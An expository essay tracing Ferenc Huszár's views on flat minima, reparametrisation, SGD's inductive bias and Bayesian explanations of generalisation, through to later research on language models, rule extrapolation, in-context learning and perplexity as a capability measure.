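The sharp copy at (10, 0.1) doesn't cause difficulty either. Under a Gaussian prior with unit variance, its log density is 49 nats below that of (1, 1), so it contributes very little to the integral. The Bayesian argument therefore still holds, but flatness is meaningful only relative to a prior, so counting the bits at a minimum isn't enough without saying which parameter values were likely beforehand.

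### Huszár's 2018 measure

Huszár began *The Generalization Mystery* (2018) as a review of a paper by Li and colleagues, who plotted the loss surface around trained networks. They rescaled the space around each minimum to counter the transformation Dinh and colleagues had used, then compared architectures by how flat their surfaces looked. Huszár did not believe their conclusions. He thought the method was weakly motivated and dealt with only one kind of reparametrisation, so the plots might still be sensitive to others.

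Huszár suggested using a ratio of two flatness measures, hoping that reparametrisation would affect both in the same way and its effect would cancel out. His candidate compared the average flatness of the loss on single minibatches with the flatness of the average loss. The average loss can be flat because the minibatch losses are all flat in the same place, or because they are sharp but have minima in different places. He expected solutions to generalise worse in the second case, because a different sample of data would move them.

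The ratio does not work with the most common measures of curvature. The Hessian of an average is the average of the Hessians, so the ratio is always 1 if curvature is measured by the trace. With the largest eigenvalue, the ratio can differ between the cases, but it still depends on the coordinates. For example, if two minibatches have diagonal Hessians with entries (2, 0) and (0, 2), the largest eigenvalue is 2 for each minibatch and 1 for the average loss, so the ratio is 2. Measuring the first parameter in units ten times as large changes the entries to (200, 0) and (0, 2), and the ratio drops to 101/100.

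Huszár then tried to build a measure from first principles, starting from a comment by the researcher Léon Bottou at a conference. Drawing minibatches from the training data resembles drawing a training set and a test set from the same source. How well a model generalises from one minibatch to another might therefore indicate how well it generalises to new data.

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the losses on two random minibatches, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the current parameters $\theta$. Someone who wants a low $f_2$ but can see only $f_1$ will go to the minimum of $f_1$. The cost of doing so is the value of $f_2$ there minus the lowest value of $f_2$. Huszár called this a kind of regret, $R$. Deep networks have many minima, so he allowed only moves $d$ of length at most $\epsilon$, small enough to treat both losses as linear:

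$$f_i(\theta + d) \approx f_i(\theta) + g_i^\top d$$

The best move for $f_1$ goes straight down its gradient as far as the limit allows, and the best move for $f_2$ does the same along its own gradient:

$$d_1 = -\epsilon\,\frac{g_1}{|g_1|}, \qquad d_2 = -\epsilon\,\frac{g_2}{|g_2|}$$

The first move changes $f_2$ by $-\epsilon\, g_2^\top g_1/|g_1|$ and the second changes it by $-\epsilon |g_2|$. Subtracting and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives

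$$\frac{R}{\epsilon} = |g_2| - \frac{g_2^\top g_1}{|g_1|} = |g_2|\,\bigl(1 - \cos(g_1, g_2)\bigr)$$

- If the gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the measure is 0. Learning from one minibatch is as good as learning from the other.
- If they are orthogonal, the measure is $|g_2|$. The move does nothing for $f_2$, which misses out on all the improvement it could have had.
- If they are opposed, the measure is $2|g_2|$, because $f_2$ gets worse by as much as it could have improved.

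Averaging over pairs of minibatches gives one number for each $\theta$. If gradients point in nearly random directions in a high-dimensional space, most pairs are almost orthogonal and the measure is close to the average gradient length. Huszár noted that this resembles the trace of the empirical Fisher information, which researchers use to measure flatness. The two are not equal, since the average length of a set of vectors is at most the square root of their average squared length.

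A Reddit reader pointed out that the new measure also depends on the parametrisation, and Huszár added a correction. Recording every parameter in units ten times as large makes every gradient ten times as long, and the measure rises tenfold. The fault lies in the limit on $d$, which uses ordinary distance between parameters. Huszár proposed limiting the change in the network's predictions instead, measured by a symmetrised KL divergence, and left the new formula as homework. For small moves the limit becomes $d^\top F d \le \epsilon^2$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the predictions react to each change in the parameters. If $F$ is invertible, the same steps give

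$$\frac{R}{\epsilon} = \sqrt{g_2^\top F^{-1} g_2} - \frac{g_2^\top F^{-1} g_1}{\sqrt{g_1^\top F^{-1} g_1}}$$

This version is unaffected by a change of coordinates, because the changes in the gradients and in $F$ cancel.

The original measure has another weakness that the post does not discuss. It cannot exceed $2|g_2|$, so it goes to zero wherever all minibatch gradients vanish, which happens when a network has fitted every training example, even if the labels are random. A network that has memorised CIFAR-10 with random labels would get the same perfect score as one that classifies new images well. Both minibatches come from data the network has already fitted, so comparing them no longer resembles comparing training and test data. Huszár acknowledged that his whole analysis might be useless.

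### The effect of one gradient step

The physicist Daniel Roberts pursued a similar idea with real test data. In *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* (2021, based on work from 2018), he derived a formula for how one gradient step changes the generalisation gap. Huszár rederived the formula in standard machine-learning notation in his *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"*.

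Let $\hat g$ be the average gradient over $N$ training examples and $\tilde g$ the average gradient over a separate test set. For a small step of size $\tau$ along $-\hat g$, the training loss changes by about $-\tau|\hat g|^2$ and the test loss by about $-\tau\,\tilde g^\top \hat g$. Now average over random draws of both sets while keeping the starting parameters fixed. The two gradients are independent, so the expected value of $\tilde g^\top\hat g$ is $|\bar g|^2$, where $\bar g$ is the true mean gradient. The expected value of $|\hat g|^2$ is larger, because it includes the noise in the training gradient:

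$$\mathbb{E}|\hat g|^2 = |\bar g|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the gradient on a single example. The expected gap therefore widens by

$$\frac{\tau}{N}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$$

Suppose $\tau = 0.1$, $N = 1{,}000$, $|\bar g|^2 = 0.2$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 50$. One step lowers the expected test loss by 0.020 and the training loss by 0.025, so the gap grows by 0.005. With 10,000 examples it would grow by only 0.0005. When gradients vary little between examples, a step lowers the test loss almost as much as the training loss.

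Like the 2018 measure, the formula uses the lengths of gradients from two samples and the angle between them, but the second sample is now new data. Huszár points out in his notes that the derivation requires starting parameters that do not depend on the training set, which is true only while training never reuses an example. In practice, training goes through the same data many times, so the parameters come to depend on it. Gradients on the training examples then no longer have the same distribution as gradients on new ones, and "the whole argument fails". The formula can therefore describe the first pass through the data, but not a network that has gone on to memorise it, which is the case Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had shown to be puzzling.

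### Removing the effect of parametrisation

The 2026 preprint *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* takes the objection by Dinh and colleagues further, arguing that the geometry of the parameter space cannot cause anything if one can change it at will. But training happens in one particular set of coordinates, and ordinary gradient descent follows a different path in another. In 2021, Huszár helped to show how much this can matter.

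*Depth Without the Magic* (Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár, 2021) studied natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix before each step. This carries the correction in the 2018 post over to training, measuring each step by how much it changes the predictions. With very small steps, natural gradient descent moves through the same sequence of functions in any smooth, locally invertible parametrisation. Comparing it with ordinary gradient descent therefore isolates the effect of parametrisation on training.

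They used linear models, where a deeper network can represent the same functions as a shallow one. Take a coefficient written as a product, $\beta = w_1 w_2$. In the limit of small steps, ordinary gradient descent changes $\beta$ at a rate

$$\dot\beta = -(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}$$

Coefficients that are already large therefore move faster than small ones, and training favours solutions in which a few coefficients are much larger than the rest. The factor $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ also measured sharpness in the earlier example. It had no effect there on what a finished network predicts, but here it affects which function training reaches.

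In one experiment, the inputs had 1,000 dimensions, only 20 of which determined the correct class. With fewer training examples than dimensions, ordinary gradient descent on two-layer and three-layer versions of the model reached up to 90% accuracy on new data, while natural gradient descent did no better than chance. Natural gradient descent did better when Kerekes and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix from a much larger sample, but still worse than ordinary gradient descent.

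They also tried to fill in the missing entries of a matrix with a simple underlying structure (rank 5). When the model is a product of two or more matrices, an ordinary gradient step that corrects one known entry also changes others in its row and column, so the model can learn about entries it has not seen. Natural gradient descent changes only the known entries, and it failed to predict the missing ones at any depth, even after an extensive search over settings.

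The advantage came from the training steps rather than the starting weights. The starting weights could have mattered, because a product of random matrices already tends towards a simple structure. But when Kerekes and colleagues started a two-layer model from weights with the statistics of a deeper one, it made almost no difference.

All these runs used the full dataset at every step, so a useful preference arose without minibatch noise, although Huszár had suggested in 2017 that SGD might fully explain generalisation. Kerekes and colleagues point out that the results don't mean natural gradient descent always generalises badly, and other researchers have found cases with noisy labels where it may do better.

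They also do not contradict Huszár's wish for an invariant measure. A score for a finished network should depend only on the function it computes, since that determines how it performs on new data, but an explanation of why training reached that function may have to depend on the parametrisation.

### How well flatness predicts generalisation

Researchers have also tried seeking flat minima on purpose. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the highest loss within a small distance of the current parameters, instead of the loss at one point. Ujváry, Telek and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference*, a paper from Huszár's group, compared it with a Bayesian method that fits a Gaussian distribution to the parameters. The Bayesian method replaces the worst change by a random one with covariance $S$. For small changes, the average loss is

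$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta + d) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(S H)$$

The second term penalises curvature, so this method does prefer flat minima, whereas the 2017 post had relied on analogy for SGD. Ujváry and colleagues noted that the PAC-Bayes proofs behind SAM give stronger guarantees for random changes. If those proofs explained SAM's success, the random version should do at least as well. In their tests, the random version came close on CIFAR-10, but SAM performed better in every comparison, and clearly better on CIFAR-100. They cautioned that limited computing power had kept them from tuning the methods fully.

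To test flatness as a predictor, one needs networks that all fit the training data but generalise differently. Zhang, Reid and colleagues made them by adding wrongly labelled examples, up to as many as there were correct ones. The more of these a network has to fit, the worse it does on new data. They trained on 500 MNIST images, sorting digits 0–4 from 5–9, and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and cats. For each network they measured Keskar and colleagues' sharpness and the prior probability of the function $f$ it had learned:

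$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[\theta \text{ gives } f]\;P(\theta)\,d\theta$$

This is the chance that random starting weights already produce $f$, where two networks count as the same function if they label all the training and test images alike. Rescaling cannot change it, because the integral covers every parameter setting that gives $f$, including all the sharp and flat copies. A classical bound connects it to generalisation. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function that makes no mistakes on $m$ training examples has an error of at most

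$$\frac{\ln(1/P(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

For $m = 500$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $P(f) = e^{-50}$, this is 10.6%.

With plain SGD, flatter networks tended to generalise better, but this correlation had much more scatter than the one between $\log P(f)$ and generalisation. Adam and Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to seek flat regions, removed the correlation between flatness and generalisation for the small fully connected network, while $\log P(f)$ predicted its accuracy as well as it had with plain SGD. Adam weakened the correlation less for a ResNet-50. Sharpness kept falling after the small MNIST network had fitted its data, although the network's function stayed the same, so the measured value depends on when training stops.

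These results favour the Bayesian quantity over flatness, but Zhang, Reid and colleagues used small two-class tasks and estimated $P(f)$ with a Gaussian process, as Mingard and colleagues had done. Deliberately wrong labels also change generalisation much more than switching optimisers normally does.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of correct data instead. They trained networks on between 0.1% and 100% of a dataset, then compared the volume of the low-loss region around each solution in the loss landscape of a small subset. To estimate the volume, they moved from each solution in 500 random directions and measured how far they could go before the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. They scaled the directions to the size of the weights to reduce the effect of reparametrisation.

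On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on a small subset had much larger low-loss regions around them than networks trained on more data, but generalised far worse. When each network was measured in the loss landscape of its own training set, the region was also smaller for larger training sets. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the largest distance shrank for each tenfold increase in data, calculated from Fan and colleagues' fitted power laws.

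| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, all data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Distance factor per tenfold data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.7% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.82 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 19.7% | 0.46 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0.58 |

Real training finds these sharp minima once it has enough data, so the objection that SGD never visits them does not apply. Most sharp minima are still bad. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images, the solutions lay in even smaller regions and generalised poorly. On a fixed dataset, SAM and smaller batches led to larger regions and better accuracy, in line with Keskar and colleagues. Flatness can therefore help rank solutions that different optimisers find on the same data, but it does not explain why more data helps.

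This should trouble a Bayesian less. Sixty images are consistent with a huge number of functions, and Bayesian inference gives most weight to those with the most prior volume. More images rule out many of these and leave functions that started with less volume. But volume estimates in so many dimensions are fragile, because the single largest distance dominates them. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, also describe earlier experiments on volume as seemingly contradictory. In one set, networks with random weights that happened to fit the training data generalised poorly.

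Fan and colleagues found a case that is harder for the 2017 argument to explain, using arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Small networks fitted the training examples early but did badly on new ones. Extending training from 500 to 5,000 epochs hardly changed the training loss but raised test accuracy dramatically, a delayed improvement called grokking. The low-loss region shrank steadily throughout. Earlier work had found that networks become more compressible during grokking, so these networks were probably becoming simpler and sharper at the same time, whereas Huszár's argument had used flatness as a sign of a short description.

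## How did language models change his view?

Large language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and Huszár at first doubted that this could achieve much. In *We May be Surprised Again*, a post of 22 March 2023, he explained why he no longer trusted his arguments.

Huszár began by saying that Bayesians and learning theorists had misused capacity bounds as arguments against deep networks, treating the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. He remembered the random-label experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues as the result that showed the theory needed fixing. In 2017 he had drawn a different lesson from it, that the networks were dumb boxes and something in their training must be making them generalise.

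### Two arguments he gave up

He had two arguments against language models. The first relied on the "no free lunch" theorems. Averaged over every way that unseen cases could turn out, no learning method beats any other, so success at predicting training text does not guarantee success at other tasks. The second was that language models have the wrong objective, because next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text, while people want it to reason and give correct answers.

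Both arguments treat the trained model as the "argmin of the loss", meaning whatever minimises the loss function. Huszár came to think this describes training poorly, because the loss doesn't determine which of an overparameterised network's many minimisers training will reach. Some of these minimisers may behave badly on everything except next-token prediction, but that is no evidence that the trained model does. A language model will be useful if good minima exist and SGD tends to find them.

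Huszár's 2023 position keeps the idea from his 2017 post that SGD has an inductive bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others, but drops the Bayesian explanation for it. In 2017 he argued that SGD should choose well because flat minima have short descriptions. The 2023 position doesn't rely on that argument, so the objections to flatness don't apply to it, but it also explains less. It would still hold if SGD found good minima for reasons unrelated to minibatch noise, as the full-batch experiments of Geiping and colleagues suggest for image networks.

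### When equal test loss hides different models

Huszár's group developed the point into a research programme. In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) distinguish two regimes. In the interpolation regime, training reaches one of many global minima of the training loss, and the open question is whether the test loss is also small. In the saturation regime, a term from earlier work by Liu and colleagues, training also reaches one of many global minima of the test loss. These minima all have the same test loss, but the solutions may differ in ways that matter to users.

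If $p$ is the true distribution of texts and $q$ the model, the expected test loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\ln q(x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the source, which no model can get below. Two models with a KL divergence near zero therefore have nearly the same test loss. But the average weights each text by its probability, so a model can do almost anything on very rare prompts at almost no cost.

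Suppose one text in a million begins with a certain prompt, and the true continuation is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. One model reproduces these probabilities exactly. A second model is identical except that it swaps the two numbers after this prompt. Its KL divergence from the truth is

$$10^{-6}\left(0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right) \approx 8 \times 10^{-8} \text{ nats}$$

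No realistic test set would reveal such a difference in loss, yet the models give opposite answers whenever someone types the prompt.

Reizinger and colleagues applied this construction to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They took a distribution $p$ that has this ability and changed it only on sequences made of examples followed by a test question, moving just enough probability from the best answer to the runner-up to reverse their order. The KL divergence between the original and changed distributions is at most a constant times the probability of such sequences, which goes to zero as the number of examples grows. So for any tolerance $\epsilon$, if the prompt is long enough, there is a model within $\epsilon$ of $p$ that answers wrongly. The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a model. Reizinger and colleagues note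 that even small Transformers with imperfect test loss learn in context, which they attribute to inductive biases.

Their experiment used prompts with a probability of exactly zero. They trained a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on strings of $a$'s followed by the same number of $b$'s, such as $aabb$. Every training string obeys two rules: the counts match, and no $a$ follows a $b$. The prompt $abaa$ breaks the second rule, but adding $bb$ would satisfy the first. Since the prompt never occurs, a model that adds $bb$ and one that stops immediately can have the same perfect test loss.

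Over 20 training runs, the Transformer completed 43.7% of such eight-token prompts according to the matching-counts rule. The untrained network never did. Reizinger and colleagues also trained one model with additional examples that taught the rule on broken prompts and another with examples that taught against it. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the rule. These control runs show that test loss does not determine this behaviour. Calling the remaining cause an inductive bias does not yet explain it.

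Models that compute exactly the same function can also have different parameters, and so can behave differently after fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. *Depth Without the Magic* had already shown, for linear models, that parametrisation affects which function training reaches. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its function. Ordinary training of the larger network led to a flatter minimum with the same pretraining loss, and the accuracy of the two after fine-tuning differed by 10%. Flatness thus reappears in the research of Huszár's group as a possible guide to how well a model adapts.

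Reizinger and colleagues also answer the wrong-objective argument. If next-token prediction does not fully describe how people will use a model, it may help that the loss leaves some behaviour undetermined, because a useful inductive bias can determine it. They compare such biases to a prior distribution over models, since training reaches some of the equally good minima more often than others. They still use Bayesian vocabulary to describe the bias, but they do not derive it from Bayes' theorem.

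### Which architectures extend a rule

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested whether the Transformer was responsible for the 43.7%, using six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM (an older recurrent network that reads one token at a time), its recent extension xLSTM, and Mamba (a state space model). They also tried a linear model, which could not learn the languages. The table gives the share of completions that obeyed one rule after the prompt broke the other, averaged over five runs. The "random" column is for a model that picks every token with equal probability.

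| Training strings | Rule still open to the model | Random | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with *b*, even number of *a*'s | Even number of *a*'s | 50.0% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 44.5% |
| *b*'s, then an even number of *a*'s | Even number of *a*'s | 50.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| *a*'s, then as many *b*'s | Equal counts | 15.4% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
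| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets paired and nested | 12.7% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
| Equal runs of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s | Equal counts | 0.3% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nesting optional | Brackets paired | 12.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 98.0% |

The Transformer did best on three languages, and the LSTM did best, alone or tied, on the other three. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the Transformer failed on the first two languages because they require telling even numbers from odd ones, which Transformers are known to struggle with. The figures are rough because they are the highest accuracy each run reached during training, and because the Transformer's standard deviation on the first language was 46 percentage points.

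The test losses support the 2024 position more strongly than the rule-breaking prompts do. On the first language, the LSTM and the Transformer had nearly equal losses (0.276 and 0.277), but on ordinary prompts that broke no rule, the LSTM produced an even number of *a*'s 92.6% of the time and the Transformer 39.3%. On the strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, the Transformer had the worst loss of the four networks (0.022 against 0.019) but extended the rule most often.

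Mészáros and colleagues then turned from what models do to what an ideal reasoner should do with a prompt that its training data rule out. Their answer is Bayesian. It adapts Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. If $D$ is the training data and each explanation $p_i$ specifies how to continue any prompt, the ideal prediction is

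$$p_R(x_n \mid x_{1:n-1}, D) = \sum_i \alpha(p_i \mid D)\; p_i(x_n \mid x_{1:n-1}), \qquad \alpha(p_i) = 2^{-K(p_i)}$$

where $K(p_i)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $p_i$. Bayes' theorem turns the prior weight $\alpha(p_i)$ into the posterior weight $\alpha(p_i \mid D)$. Take two explanations that fit the training strings equally well but continue $abaa$ differently, one with a 40-bit program and one with a 45-bit program. The shorter one starts with 32 times the weight, and no amount of training data changes that ratio. The prior therefore decides what to do with an impossible prompt, however large the dataset.

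Nobody can compute this prediction, so it serves only as a standard of comparison. A Transformer showed a similar preference during training. It first learned the simpler rule, to put *a*'s before *b*'s, and only then learned to produce equal numbers of each. Mészáros and colleagues describe their argument linking this to rule extrapolation as informal.

### Bayesian inference inside the prompt

Language models also led to a new Bayesian claim, separate from the one of 2017. The 2017 claim was about training, in which SGD chooses the parameters. The newer claim is that a trained network, whose parameters no longer change, completes a prompt as if it were inferring the hidden source that produced the prompt.

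Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked this out for artificial documents. Each document has a hidden concept $\theta$, drawn from a prior $p_0$, which governs its text throughout. Over all documents, the probability of a text $o_1, \dots, o_T$ is a mixture:

$$p(o_1, \dots, o_T) = \int p(o_1, \dots, o_T \mid \theta)\, p_0(\theta)\, d\theta$$

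In their setting, each $p(\cdot \mid \theta)$ is a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each one. A model that predicts such texts well has to work out the concept from the tokens so far. Given the prompt "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American", followed by another name, it should infer that the concept is nationality. For a prompt $S$, the Bayesian prediction is

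$$p(y \mid S) = \int p(y \mid S, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid S)\, d\theta$$

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this prediction converges to the right answer as the number of examples grows, even though a list of examples is an unusual document.

For prompts that resemble the training data, the account has held up well. In *Learning Source Structure* (2026), small two-layer Transformers came close to a Bayesian predictor that knows the structure of the source, on sources ranging from biased coins to mixtures of several families. When the structure was hidden, more layers and longer training closed most of the gap. This is roughly what one should expect, because training lowers the expected loss on the mixture, and the Bayesian prediction minimises that loss.

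This argument doesn't determine what happens on other prompts. Huszár worked through the problem in an undated note, *A Research Question*, using a model that learns from two kinds of sequence. Token A appears two thirds of the time in one kind and one third of the time in the other. In the test sequence, A appears half the time.

After a prompt with $d$ more A's than B's, and equal prior weights, the posterior odds in favour of the A-rich source are $2^d$. A fair coin gives 55 A's in 100 tokens quite often, which makes the odds 1,024 to 1. The Bayesian predictor then gives another A a probability of almost exactly 2/3, although the true probability is 1/2. Relying on one source gives an average loss of 1.085 bits per token, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that keeps the two sources equally weighted. More data does not help, because the posterior keeps concentrating on one wrong source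 or the other.

A tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1, shifts toward one source more slowly. With a power of 0.1, the same prompt gives odds of 2 to 1, a prediction of 5/9 and a loss of about 1.009 bits. However, tempering also slows learning when one of the two sources produced the sequence. Only about one in 4,500 of the 100-token training sequences has exactly 50 A's, so training does little to push a network toward either behaviour. Huszár ended the note by asking what the model would do.

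In a 2025 workshop paper, *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, including Huszár, found in small-scale experiments that Transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single component of the mixture. They liken this to tempering and say that it may be an advantage when none of the components is right.

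They also found that Transformers generalised compositionally, combining parts of what they had learned in a new way, on prompts that were impossible under every component of the training mixture. This is harder to reconcile with Bayesian inference, because for such prompts Bayes' theorem divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a closely related paper, reports the same result and hypothesises that Transformers learn general algorithms as well as fitting the training mixture.

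Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no generalised form of Bayesian inference "using only the training data" can explain this behaviour. A Bayesian who considers all programs and prefers short ones, like the ideal reasoner of Mészáros and colleagues, has an answer for impossible prompts, but that answer comes from the prior rather than the training data. The finding shows that, for small models on artificial tasks, the mixture of training sources does not fully account for what the network has learned.

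### Test loss as a measure of capability

Reizinger and colleagues held that language models often operate near saturation, where test loss reveals little about the abilities people care about. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should measure progress by that same loss, comparing their models by perplexity and using it to inform shared safety standards. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token on text the model has not seen.

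OpenAI's evaluation uses code from its own software. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the figures for 13 models to calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February.

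These numbers count against part of the 2024 paper. If later models reach 0.76 on the same data, GPT-4 was at least 0.15 above the lowest possible loss, so it was not close to saturation on that data. The further falls in loss also came with large gains in ability. But Pachocki compares models with different losses, whereas the mathematical argument of Reizinger and colleagues is about models with equal or almost equal losses. Two models at 0.76 can still behave differently on rare prompts, even though lower loss can be a good sign of greater ability overall. A trend within one company also cannot show that lower loss alone caused the gains, since much else about the models changed over the same years.

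According to overfeed.news's summary, Pachocki's own post gives an example of what perplexity leaves out, which is that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not reduce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, strongly agreed that better measures of progress are needed and called perplexity a good candidate. His post also quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but thought it much better than computing power alone.

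### The reflections of January 2026

In January 2026 Huszár revisited *Deep Learning is Easy – Learn Something Harder*, which he had written ten years earlier, and acknowledged that his forecasts had failed. Simple methods turned out to have inductive biases that he had not foreseen and that remain unexplained. He writes on his page that he expects to be away from his professorship for an extended period to work on his company's language models for programming.

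He also described slowly moving away from his "Bayesian upbringing" and pointed readers to his 2019 post on secular Bayesianism. This shift had therefore begun well before he changed his mind about language models.
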